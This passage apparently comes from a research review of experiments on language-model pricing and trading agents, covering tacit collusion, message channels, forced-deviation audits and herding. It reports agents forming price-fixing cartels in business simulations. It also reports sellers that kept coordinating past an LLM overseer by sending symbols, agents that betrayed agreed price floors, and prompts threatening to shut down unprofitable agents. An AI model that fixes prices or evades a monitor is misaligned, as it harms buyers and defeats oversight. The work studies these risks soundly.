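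The agents charged supracompetitive prices even without the advice, and the advice didn't significantly change their total profit. It made prices steadier and brought each firm's profit closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03 after the third round). The steadier pricing carried over to the new markets, which weren't used to write the advice.

The result is weaker evidence about competitors that improve their prompts separately, because Tian used one model to revise a single set of advice for both firms, drawing on both firms' private records and aiming to increase their combined profit. This setup is more like two firms hiring the same consultant, and it could arise in practice if competitors bought their pricing agents from the same supplier.

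### The language of the prompt

If small changes in wording can affect prices, translating the prompt might too. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, compared English and Portuguese versions of the same prompts. Both work at CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Their simulated market had a competitive price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8, and each simulation lasted 400 rounds. These are the two firms' median prices when both used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

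| Version | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 6.80 and 6.20 | 7.10 and 7.00 |
| Prompt encouraging the agents to explore prices | 7.30 and 7.30 | 8.30 and 8.30 |
| The same encouragement, with messages between agents | 6.79 and 6.82 | 4.95 and 5.44 |

Without messages, prices were higher in Portuguese. With messages, they were much lower, below the competitive level, although Neves and Bussmann write that the Portuguese agents did better in that case too. They also tested Sabiá-3, a model that the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained on Brazilian material, but only in Portuguese. When they encouraged it to explore, the two firms' median prices were 7.01 and 8.90, well above the monopoly price.

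For each version, Neves and Bussmann report a single run that they chose as representative. Even with identical prompts, runs can end at very different prices, as the DeepSeek markets did. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the language caused these differences or whether two runs in English would have shown them too.

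## Markets with different agents, more sellers or a message channel

In most of the experiments so far, two firms used the same model with the same instructions. Real competitors often differ in their software, their data and how long they will wait for a profit, and many markets have more than two sellers. Keppo and colleagues varied these features one at a time in the two-firm pricing game. They ran each version ten times, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

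| Pair of agents | Average price | Rise over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent cannot see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient language model against a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient language model against a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
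| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |

### Patience and data

The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents one of 0. Threats of punishment don't deter an impatient agent, so the grim-trigger model predicts that one such agent is enough to restore competition.

Prices fell only about halfway, however. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the impatient one at 1.60. The most profitable reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, so the impatient agent was charging roughly what a firm that cares only about current profit would charge. At 1.65 and 1.60, the patient agent earns 0.264 and the impatient one 0.298, compared with 0.223 each under competition. The 10% rise therefore doesn't require any threat of punishment, only that one seller keeps its price high and the other responds to it.

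Keppo and colleagues model unequal data by assuming that a firm notices a rival's price cut only with some probability. If the firm always notices the cut, collusion at the monopoly price still requires a discount factor of at least 0.39. The minimum rises to 0.56 if the firm notices half the time, because punishment is then half as likely, and to 0.87 if it notices one time in ten.

This explains why prices should fall, but not why they fell so far. At a discount factor of 0.95, a 3.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. In a market without random demand, the agent with less data could also detect a rival's price cut from the drop in its own sales. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, this agent kept its price at 1.60. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55. The agents never established a high price, so neither could cheat by undercutting it.

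Model size has no role in this theory and made little difference to the final price, but the mixed pair took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. In the run described in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented. The larger model then moved to 1.75, just below its rival's 1.80, which gives it a profit of 0.343 against 0.300 for the smaller one.

### Opponents that use other algorithms

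Prices never settled when a language model faced a Q-learner. Keppo and colleagues therefore recorded the lower of the two final prices, so the rises of 2% and 8% understate the average. They argue that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate.

A simpler explanation is that the Q-learners had trained with each other, and such agents lose most of their collusion when paired with any new partner. Without a test against unfamiliar Q-learners, we can't tell whether the difference between algorithms mattered.

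Language models can raise prices together with some very simple pricing programs. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. They used their market with identical products, where firms with equal prices split the customers. From the third period on, the language model charged the same price as the rule, so both firms kept selling. The rule therefore kept raising its price, and both firms reached the price ceiling in period 21.

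Language models often outperformed learning algorithms by undercutting them. One type of language-model agent earned 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 periods against each of four standard learning algorithms. Three of the four were bandit algorithms, which were still trying out prices far above cost. The advantage disappeared against algorithms that calculate what every price would have earned. One of these earned 71% of the combined profit against another type of language-model agent by pricing just below it.

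### A second model, and instructions to avoid collusion

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per version. They also tested a prompt that told the agents to avoid collusion without explaining how.

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Average price | Average price when told to avoid collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one impatient | 2.00 | 1.05 |
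| One agent cannot see the other's past prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Differences between the agents again lowered the price, and Keppo and colleagues take this as support for their main result. But the patient pair had already been charging more than the monopoly price of 1.925. Two firms earn 0.239 each if both charge 2.31, barely more than under competition, and 0.333 each if both charge 2.00. Making one agent impatient therefore probably raised the sellers' profits.

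The instruction to avoid collusion brought prices close to the unit cost of 1 in three of the four versions. This is well below the competitive price, and each firm could have earned more immediately by charging more. Two impatient agents also priced too low without the instruction, so GPT-5-mini seems to price poorly in this market when it isn't trying to keep prices up.

Other models respond differently to the same kind of instruction. It raised prices with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, as described earlier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion in a quantity-setting market. Keppo and colleagues add that firms have little reason to include such an instruction and that authorities would struggle to verify it.

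### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues report price rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, all measured from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises as sellers join, so the comparison understates the effect in larger markets.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Reported rise over 1.47 | Rise over the market's own competitive price | Price index |
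|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Measured this way, four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two, and five sellers were still clearly above the competitive level. The figure for five is the lowest price in the final period, because those runs never settled. Three sellers ended exactly at the monopoly price of 2.00, though this may be partly luck, since 2.00 is also an obvious round number to agree on.

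Four and five sellers did worse even though the agents were patient enough to sustain the monopoly price and could see every rival's past prices. Sustaining that price requires a discount factor of at least 0.39 with two sellers, 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five, and all the agents had 0.95. But settling on a common price became harder with more sellers, taking 195 periods with two, 208 with three and 542 with four.

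Even this pattern may not hold generally. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, again with identical products, four language-model agents kept prices at the ceiling, while three agents in a separate run kept undercutting each other and starting again.

### Which model leads and which gains

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tests markets of four firms that run Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, using a cheap version of each with little or no reasoning. Each mix had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table compares what the models earned in mixed markets with what they earned in markets of their own.

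| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of those models' own markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Most differences for individual mixes were also too uncertain to rely on after correcting for multiple comparisons. The strongest evidence that mixing reduces collusion comes from the market with all four models, where profits were close to the competitive level.

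Gemini seems to lead because it opens at a higher price, 3.00 in every run compared with 2.50 for Claude. Prices fell for about 30 periods, and then both models mostly stopped changing them, so a market that starts high tends to stay high. After that point, when a rival newly undercut it, Gemini cut its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%.

The leader did not gain the most. In markets with two models, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market with all four models, Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. An investigator who looks for the firm that profited most could therefore miss the one whose software raised the price.

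GPT's main effect was to make markets unstable, because it kept moving its price towards its rivals' prices. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

Bichler and colleagues found a similar division of roles between two agents that used the same model in different ways. One agent saw the full price history and named a single price each period, while the other saw a summary and gave probabilities for several prices. When both could see their rival's prices, the first agent kept its price at the ceiling. The second matched that price two-thirds of the time, undercut it by one step the rest of the time, and earned 66% of the profit.

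When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, the average price fell by about a quarter but stayed well above the competitive level. The first agent repeatedly raised its price, cut it briefly to win back customers and raised it again. The second agent followed just below the first's price and earned 71% of the profit. Hiding rivals' prices may therefore be a weaker remedy when agents differ. But these are single runs, and the roles can switch, as in a related test with GPT-5.6 Terra where the agent that saw the full history took 96% of the profit.

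### Dividing products instead of raising a shared price

Firms that sell several products can avoid competing if each stops selling some of them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two firms that sell products A and B and choose how much of each to produce. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main version, firm 1 makes A for 40 and B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse.

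If the firms compete, each sells 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, at a price of 63.3, and earns 1,444 per round. If each sells only its lower-cost product, as a monopolist, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800, while buyers' total gain falls by a third.

In one run that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the products completely between themselves without communicating, and buyers gained 27% less than under competition. Neither agent returned to the product it had dropped, although making 20 units of it would have earned an extra 200 per round at first. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation, and one agent's notes mentioned that risk.

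The inference is weaker than it looks because Lin and colleagues did not force an agent to return and observe the response. Their prompt also suggested that making little or none of a product could be worthwhile, especially when its cost is high, which is close to recommending the outcome they found. Part of the division is also efficient, because each firm ends up making the product it can make more cheaply.

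Efficiency is a weaker explanation for dividing the market in a version with costs of 49 and 50. Competing firms would each sell 35 units of one product and 33 of the other, but the agents in the run shown still divided the market. Several other models also divided the products, but only a few limited production enough to harm buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same kind of market and found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

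### Sellers that can send each other messages

In all the experiments above, agents could respond only to prices, quantities and their own results. With a message channel, one agent can propose a price and another can accept it. This is explicit agreement rather than tacit collusion, and it is weak evidence of whether agents would coordinate without a channel. Existing competition law also applies to it more easily, because the law generally requires an agreement and the messages may record one.

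*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the midpoint between its bid and ask. The main experiments use GPT-4.1.

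| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers with a message channel asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike over time. But they earned less in total, which means they sold fewer lots. With only ten sessions per condition, the uncertainty ranges overlap for both price and profit, so neither difference is certain. In the Brazilian tests described earlier, messages between agents lowered prices.

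Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two values. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand. A price of $96 shows that sellers got a better deal, but it isn't enough to show that they colluded.

The pressure came from a message saying that management tracked each seller's average trade price and would decommission sellers that did not keep healthy margins. Sellers could meet this demand by refusing to sell at low prices, with or without their rivals' cooperation. The higher prices are therefore weak evidence that pressure causes collusion.

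The overseer, another language model, read the sellers' messages. If it found serious collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. Prices and signs of coordination fell, but some sellers kept trying to coordinate with symbols such as a downward arrow. When sellers also received the CEO's message, oversight barely changed the price.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes a smaller market with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The prompt told agents to maximise profit and explained how to send messages, but did not suggest what to say. Agents from every major developer proposed minimum prices, and some arranged to take turns winning the best trade ("Let's rotate who gets the high bid").

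A separate language model, o3, read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These rates describe what agents wrote, and the post does not compare prices with and without the message channel.

Some of the examples of collusion are also doubtful. When sellers could not message each other, some agreed with a buyer on the exact bid and ask for their next trade. The scoring model labeled this collusion, but a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price is usually bargaining.

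### Cartels in simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives agents a longer and less structured task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude had formed a cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Later Claude models also joined cartels, though Opus 4.8 did so less than its predecessors, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion.

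In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its emails about coordination was more than twice as high.

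Agents can agree on a minimum price and then break the agreement. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing a TechCrunch report). The one-cent cut made Sol the cheapest seller. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

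The instructions in these tests also encourage ruthless behaviour. In the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt included a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on that model's system card (its developer's published safety report). Such a threat gives an agent equally good reasons to propose a cartel and to betray it.

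## Tests of whether language-model agents enforce high prices

The language-model experiments described so far did not force agents to deviate, so they can't show whether an agent would have punished a price cut. Tran and Yu ran forced-deviation tests on thirteen prompted language models, on small models they trained themselves, and on Q-learning agents. They used the two-firm pricing game and Kyle's trading market.

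### How the audit works

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a rival that lowers its price after another agent is forced to cut its own might have done so anyway. Tran and Yu therefore make two copies of a running market, including the agents' price histories and notes. In one copy, they force an agent to deviate for a single period, for example by cutting its price 10%, and they leave the other undisturbed. Both use the same random seeds, which fix the models' random choices, so any difference between the copies should come from the deviation.

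Take the earlier example, in which both firms charge 1.81 and one of them, here the forced agent, cuts its price to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period in this copy and 1.81 in the undisturbed one. Its response is 0.18 for a cut of 0.18, or 1 per unit, which is a full match. If both firms then return to 1.81, the forced agent's profits are:

| Period | Forced agent's price | Rival's price | Forced agent's profit | Profit without the cut |
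|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cut | 1.63 | 1.81 | 0.367 | 0.328 |
| Rival matches | 1.81 | 1.63 | 0.229 | 0.328 |
| Afterwards | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.328 | 0.328 |

The agent gains 0.039 from the price cut and then loses 0.099. At a discount factor of 0.95, its net loss is 0.055, about a quarter of one period's competitive profit.

If the rival cared only about current profit, it would cut its price to about 1.73, and the forced agent would roughly break even on its own cut. At these prices, a loss for the forced agent is therefore weak evidence of punishment, so for prompted agents Tran and Yu rely mainly on the size of the rival's response.

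They add three checks:

- **Agents that cannot collude.** Some agents trade alone, and others have instructions to maximise only the current period's profit. If these agents behave the same way as the others, the behaviour doesn't depend on fear of later punishment.
- **Changes of scale.** Multiplying every price and cost by ten leaves the collusion index of every equilibrium unchanged, and so does scaling up the noise trading in the Kyle market. An index that moves is a sign that the agent follows a fixed rule.
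- **Agents told to punish.** Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to hold the monopoly price and answer a cut with one period at the competitive price. Its response was 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost the forced agent more than two periods' competitive profit. The test can therefore detect punishment in the pricing game.

### Prompted pricing agents

Of the nine prompted pricing models, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. The table gives each model's price index at two currency scales and its response to a 10% cut.

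| Model | Price index, unit cost of 1 | Price index, unit cost of 10 | Response per unit of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.09 (larger cut) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | not tested | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
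| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | not tested | 1.01 |

Several models charged high prices without defending them, and many of these prices depended on the currency. Phi-4 charged about 1.86 when its unit cost was 1, close to the monopoly price. When its cost was 10, it charged about 14.30, slightly below the competitive price of 14.73. Tran and Yu call this anchoring, because the model seems to settle on familiar numbers instead of working out how much customers will pay.

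Qwen3-32B came closest to an exception. When a rival made larger price cuts, it lowered its own price by 0.51 for each unit of the rival's cut, somewhat more than a firm maximising current profit would. But it responded almost as strongly (0.48) when instructed to ignore the future, so the response doesn't seem meant to protect later profits.

The results also weaken the regression evidence from Fish and colleagues. When Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b to ignore future profit, the same regression showed it responding to its rival's last price twice as strongly as GPT-4 had (0.21), although such an agent has no reason to punish its rival.

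### GPT-5.2's price matching

Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 for eight sessions of 100 periods, using the instructions that had produced GPT-4's highest prices. On average, it fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have matched 37% of the cut. When told to consider only the current period, GPT-5.2 charged competitive prices and matched 45% of a cut, close to the 40% expected at those prices.

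Matching price cuts did not reliably lead to high profits. Only two sessions settled at cartel-like prices, about 1.81 and 1.87, where the firms earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. Two others settled at low prices, two still had falling prices at period 100, and in another the two firms charged very different prices. In the remaining session, both firms settled at about 2.56 and earned only 61% of the competitive profit. One of them planned to match any price below 2.55 and later return to 2.56, so it was defending a price that reduced both firms' profits.

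The researchers then returned to the two cartel-like sessions and forced six price cuts in each. The rival matched all twelve in full. One firm wrote in its notes about "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium", and in other sessions GPT-5.2's plans included rules to match a cut without going lower. Shops use a similar rule when they promise to match any competitor's price, which leaves competitors little to gain from a discount.

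In the 1.81 session, Tran and Yu also kept the history and notes but changed the objective to current profit only. The rival then lowered its price by 0.40 for each unit of a cut, about what maximising current profit would imply. It could still read the plan to match cuts, but followed it fully only when the objective included future profit. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 matched cuts to protect later profits, although it comes from four forced cuts in one session that the researchers chose for its high prices.

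In the repeat by Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a price index of 0.70 and a profit index of 0.43, while Tran and Yu report a price index of 1.23 and a profit index of 0.27. Prices started high and fell slowly, so 100-period runs would probably give a higher average than the original design's 300-period runs. Tran and Yu's price index also comes from only eight sessions, which ended very differently, so its uncertainty range runs from about 0.5 to almost 2 and includes 0.70.

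Both studies ended their instructions the same way, so the wording of the goal doesn't explain the gap. The agents' memory might, because Tran and Yu kept the original files for plans and insights while Fish and colleagues tested a newer memory design. The studies differ mainly in what they measured. Fish and colleagues showed that GPT-5.2 charges prices above the competitive level, and Tran and Yu showed that it matches price cuts but seldom turns this into a stable, profitable cartel.

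### Traders that hold back without punishing

In the Kyle market, traders should double their orders when the amount of noise trading doubles, because each order then moves the price half as much. Prompted models that didn't reason before answering barely changed theirs. These are the average orders of two Qwen3-8B traders when the asset is worth 1 more than expected:

| Noise trading | Each trader's order | Competitive order | Cartel's order | Collusion index (trading volume) |
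|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.27 | −5.10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.37 |

In the market with the least noise, these traders ordered more than twice the competitive amount. A researcher who tested only the noisiest market would conclude that they were limiting their orders more than a cartel would.

Reasoning helped but did not always remove the problem. GPT-5.4-nano adjusted its orders to the noise, but it traded about half of what it would trade alone, whether it had one rival or two. With one rival, that amount happens to be close to the cartel's order. GPT-5.5 traded at the competitive level.

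Tran and Yu ran 140 forced-deviation tests on language-model traders that had not been told to punish. Two showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. Most of these tests are weak evidence because the traders saw only the total of all orders, and even traders told to punish hardly responded in that setting. The 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders are more convincing. None showed a significant response, while traders told to punish clearly responded in the same setting.

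Q-learning traders also limited their trading without enforcement. Their collusion index for trading volume was 0.86, but when one trader was forced to deviate, it gained 23% of a period's competitive profit and its rival did not react. Learners that ignored the future traded even less, and agents stopped holding back when they calculated what every possible order would have earned. Both results fit the over-pruning bias that Dou and colleagues described.

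In a market with very little noise, rivals responded to a deviation, but it still gained about 1% of a period's profit. The price triggers that Dou and colleagues found in such markets may therefore be too weak to deter even a brief deviation.

### What training teaches

Tran and Yu also trained language models by reinforcement learning. The model played the same session several times, and training raised the probability of choices that earned more than the average across those plays. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Before training, it typically charged 8.60 and earned 13% of the competitive profit.

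When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned to add 0.50 to its cost whatever its rival did, which was close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It still added 0.50 when the cost was 10 and the competitive markup was 4.73.

Other runs used a scripted rival. Once each agent was trained, the researchers paired it with a copy of itself, as might happen if two competitors used the same model. A pair counted as enforcing if it kept its price index at 0.5 or more, responded to a 10% price cut by lowering prices more than ordinary profit-maximising would explain, and made the original cut unprofitable.

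| Training | Runs | High prices with a copy | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a rival that copies the agent's last price | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Against a rival that cheats | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Against a cheating rival, with some price wars forced | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Q-learning against a cheating rival | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Against the scripted rival, which copied their prices, undercutting won customers for only one period, so the agents learned to keep prices high. Two copies of such an agent both charged 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when one was forced to cut its price by 10%, the other did not react, and the cut gained the first agent 39% of a period's competitive profit. The scripted rival had never cut its price first, so the agents had no chance to learn how to respond.

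The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods. The agents learned to copy its last price, which won back customers as soon as the rival returned to the monopoly price. When two copies of such an agent were paired, they also usually charged 2.00, but each matched the other's cuts. Their prices and profits were almost the same as those of the pairs that never reacted. Because the prices hardly varied, a regression on past prices could not have distinguished the two kinds of pair.

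Enforcement was limited. In three of the seven high-price pairs, a 10% price cut was profitable even though the rival matched it. After one firm cut to 1.80, its rival charged 1.80 while the first firm returned to 2.00. The two then kept swapping prices, so the firm that cut first was cheaper every other period. Small cuts could also be profitable because 2.00 is above the monopoly price, and both firms earn slightly more at 1.90.

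If the agent answered the cheating rival's price cut with a price well below the competitive level, the rival stopped cheating for ten periods, and the agent earned about 5% more overall than by matching the cut. The model did not learn this response in any of the nine runs, because it tried it at most 23 times in about 40,000 replies. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also rarely tried it.

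When the researchers forced such a price war in one reply out of ten, the language models learned to use it in all four runs, but in three of them only in situations like those where it had been forced. Q-learning agents, which try every price at random, learned it in 49 of 50 runs with about thirty times as much experience. The language models seem to have failed to learn the price war on their own because they hardly ever tried it, rather than because it was unprofitable.

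### What agents write and what they do

Agents' written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether they collude. In Tran and Yu's tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Qwen3-8B mentioned them in about 15% of its responses when it reasoned before answering, but did not punish price cuts. Lee and Park (2026) reached the same conclusion about written reasoning in *Faithful yet Collusive*, after comparing nine models' stated reasoning with their pricing.

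Similarly, when Qwen3-8B traders could send messages, about 80% of the messages in periods with news to trade on proposed acting together. No message threatened a rival, and no trader responded to a forced deviation. Garra counted 1,610 sentences about price wars in the plans of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, but treats them only as a description of the agents' reasoning. The implantation experiment by Fish and colleagues showed that such sentences can affect the next price, but an agent may price cautiously without being willing to punish a rival.

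### Limits of the audit

A test that forces one-period deviations can miss an agent that punishes only large or repeated deviations. It can also miss longer deviations that would be profitable, as with the Q-learning pricing agents. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) uses a similar pair of copies but compares the rival's prices over 25 rounds, while Tran and Yu followed most agents for four to eight periods after the deviation. The longer window makes a slow reaction easier to see.

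The training results come from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and only a few runs of each kind. Four of nine pairs enforced high prices, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model prompted in the pricing tests, so the results are weak evidence of how common punishment is among the most capable models.

The method also requires a market that researchers can copy, and nobody can copy a real market with its customers and competitors. An investigator would instead have to test a firm's agent in a simulated replica, or force price changes in some real markets and compare them with similar markets left alone. Even in the simulations, undisturbed copies of models running on OpenAI's servers gave the same answer only 23% to 45% of the time, compared with at least 94% for a model on the researchers' own machines.

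## Experiments on herding by language-model traders

When traders hold back from trading on news, the price doesn't fully reflect it. The opposite danger is that many traders buy or sell together, through herding or correlated trading, and push the price away from the asset's value. Most experiments with language models test only one of the two.

### Information cascades

In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that copying others can be sensible for each trader and still mislead the group. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 and sells at a fixed price of 0.50. Traders act one after another. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier traders did, but not their signals.

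The first two traders get good signals and buy. A third trader who infers this puts the chance that the share is worth 1 at 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 0.845. If the third trader's own signal is bad, it cancels one of the good ones and lowers the estimate to 0.70, which is still above the price, so the third trader buys anyway. The third trader would have bought with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from the purchase, faces the same choice and also buys. This is an information cascade, in which a hundred purchases can reflect the information in only two signals. If traders whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal, the crowd settles on the wrong side in 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%, of cases.

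A price that responds to trades can prevent this. If the two purchases raise the price to 0.845, the third trader still values the share at 0.70 and sells, which adds its bad signal to the price. Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed that herding can return when the market maker is unsure whether anyone has news. Suppose there is a 15% chance of news and, if there is news, 95% of traders are informed. Two purchases then raise the price only to 0.58. An informed trader knows that there is news, so even with a bad signal it values the share at 0.69 and buys.

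### The Federal Reserve experiment

Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested this model on 32 finance professionals in London. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), both of the US Federal Reserve System, replaced the professionals with language models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all released in 2024 or early 2025, and averaged the results. In every period, they asked each agent what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so they could see whether the signal changed its decision.

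| Decision | People, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | Models, price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one signal, does not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Makes the same trade with either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Does not trade with either signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

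The models never herded, but Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in only 5% or 6% of their decisions, so the difference in herding is small. A larger difference is that people often chose not to trade, regardless of their signal, while the models almost never did this.

Herding is sometimes more profitable than following your own signal. When the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions. In one session, the price stood at 62 on a scale from 0 to 100 after four purchases and one sale. A trader with an unfavorable signal should have valued the asset at 83 and bought. Claude 3.7 used only its signal, valued the asset at 30, and chose to sell.

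Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price never moved, as in the first example above. The models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although herding would have been more profitable in about a third of decisions. They avoided herding mostly because they ignored the information in other traders' decisions. This also explains why some models traded against the crowd when the price adjusted fully. After four sales and one purchase had lowered the price to about 15, two agents would have bought even with a bad signal, because they still valued the asset at 30.

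The researchers then added a line to the prompt whenever herding was optimal in theory. With that line, agents in the slow-price market herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the laboratory currency. This shows that the models will herd when told to, but it doesn't show that they can recognise when herding is profitable. A trading firm would want the extra profit, though, and could try to train its agents to recognise those situations.

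In most simulations based on these decisions, the herding agents brought the price to the asset's true value faster than the original agents did. After 100 periods, three-quarters of the runs had a price error of 0.13 or less. In the worst run, a cascade had started from wrong signals, and the price was off by 99.99.

Hansen and Lee had labelled the signals white and blue. In a further variation, they used red for a good signal and green for a bad one, and the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51%, from 99% when the colours had their usual meaning. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while the newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. The Claude 3.5 agents all made the same mistake because they were the same model, not because they copied one another.

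### Correlated orders without copying

Shared mistakes matter because they do not cancel out. Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell one unit, with equal probability. If they decide independently, most purchases offset sales, and the net order has a standard deviation of √100, or 10 units. If the correlation between any two traders' orders is 0.3, even though no trader sees another's order, the variance becomes 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.3, or 3,070, and the standard deviation is about 55 units. With the same price impact per unit, the price typically moves more than five times as far.

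A larger crowd does not solve the problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write the variance of the average order as

variance = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

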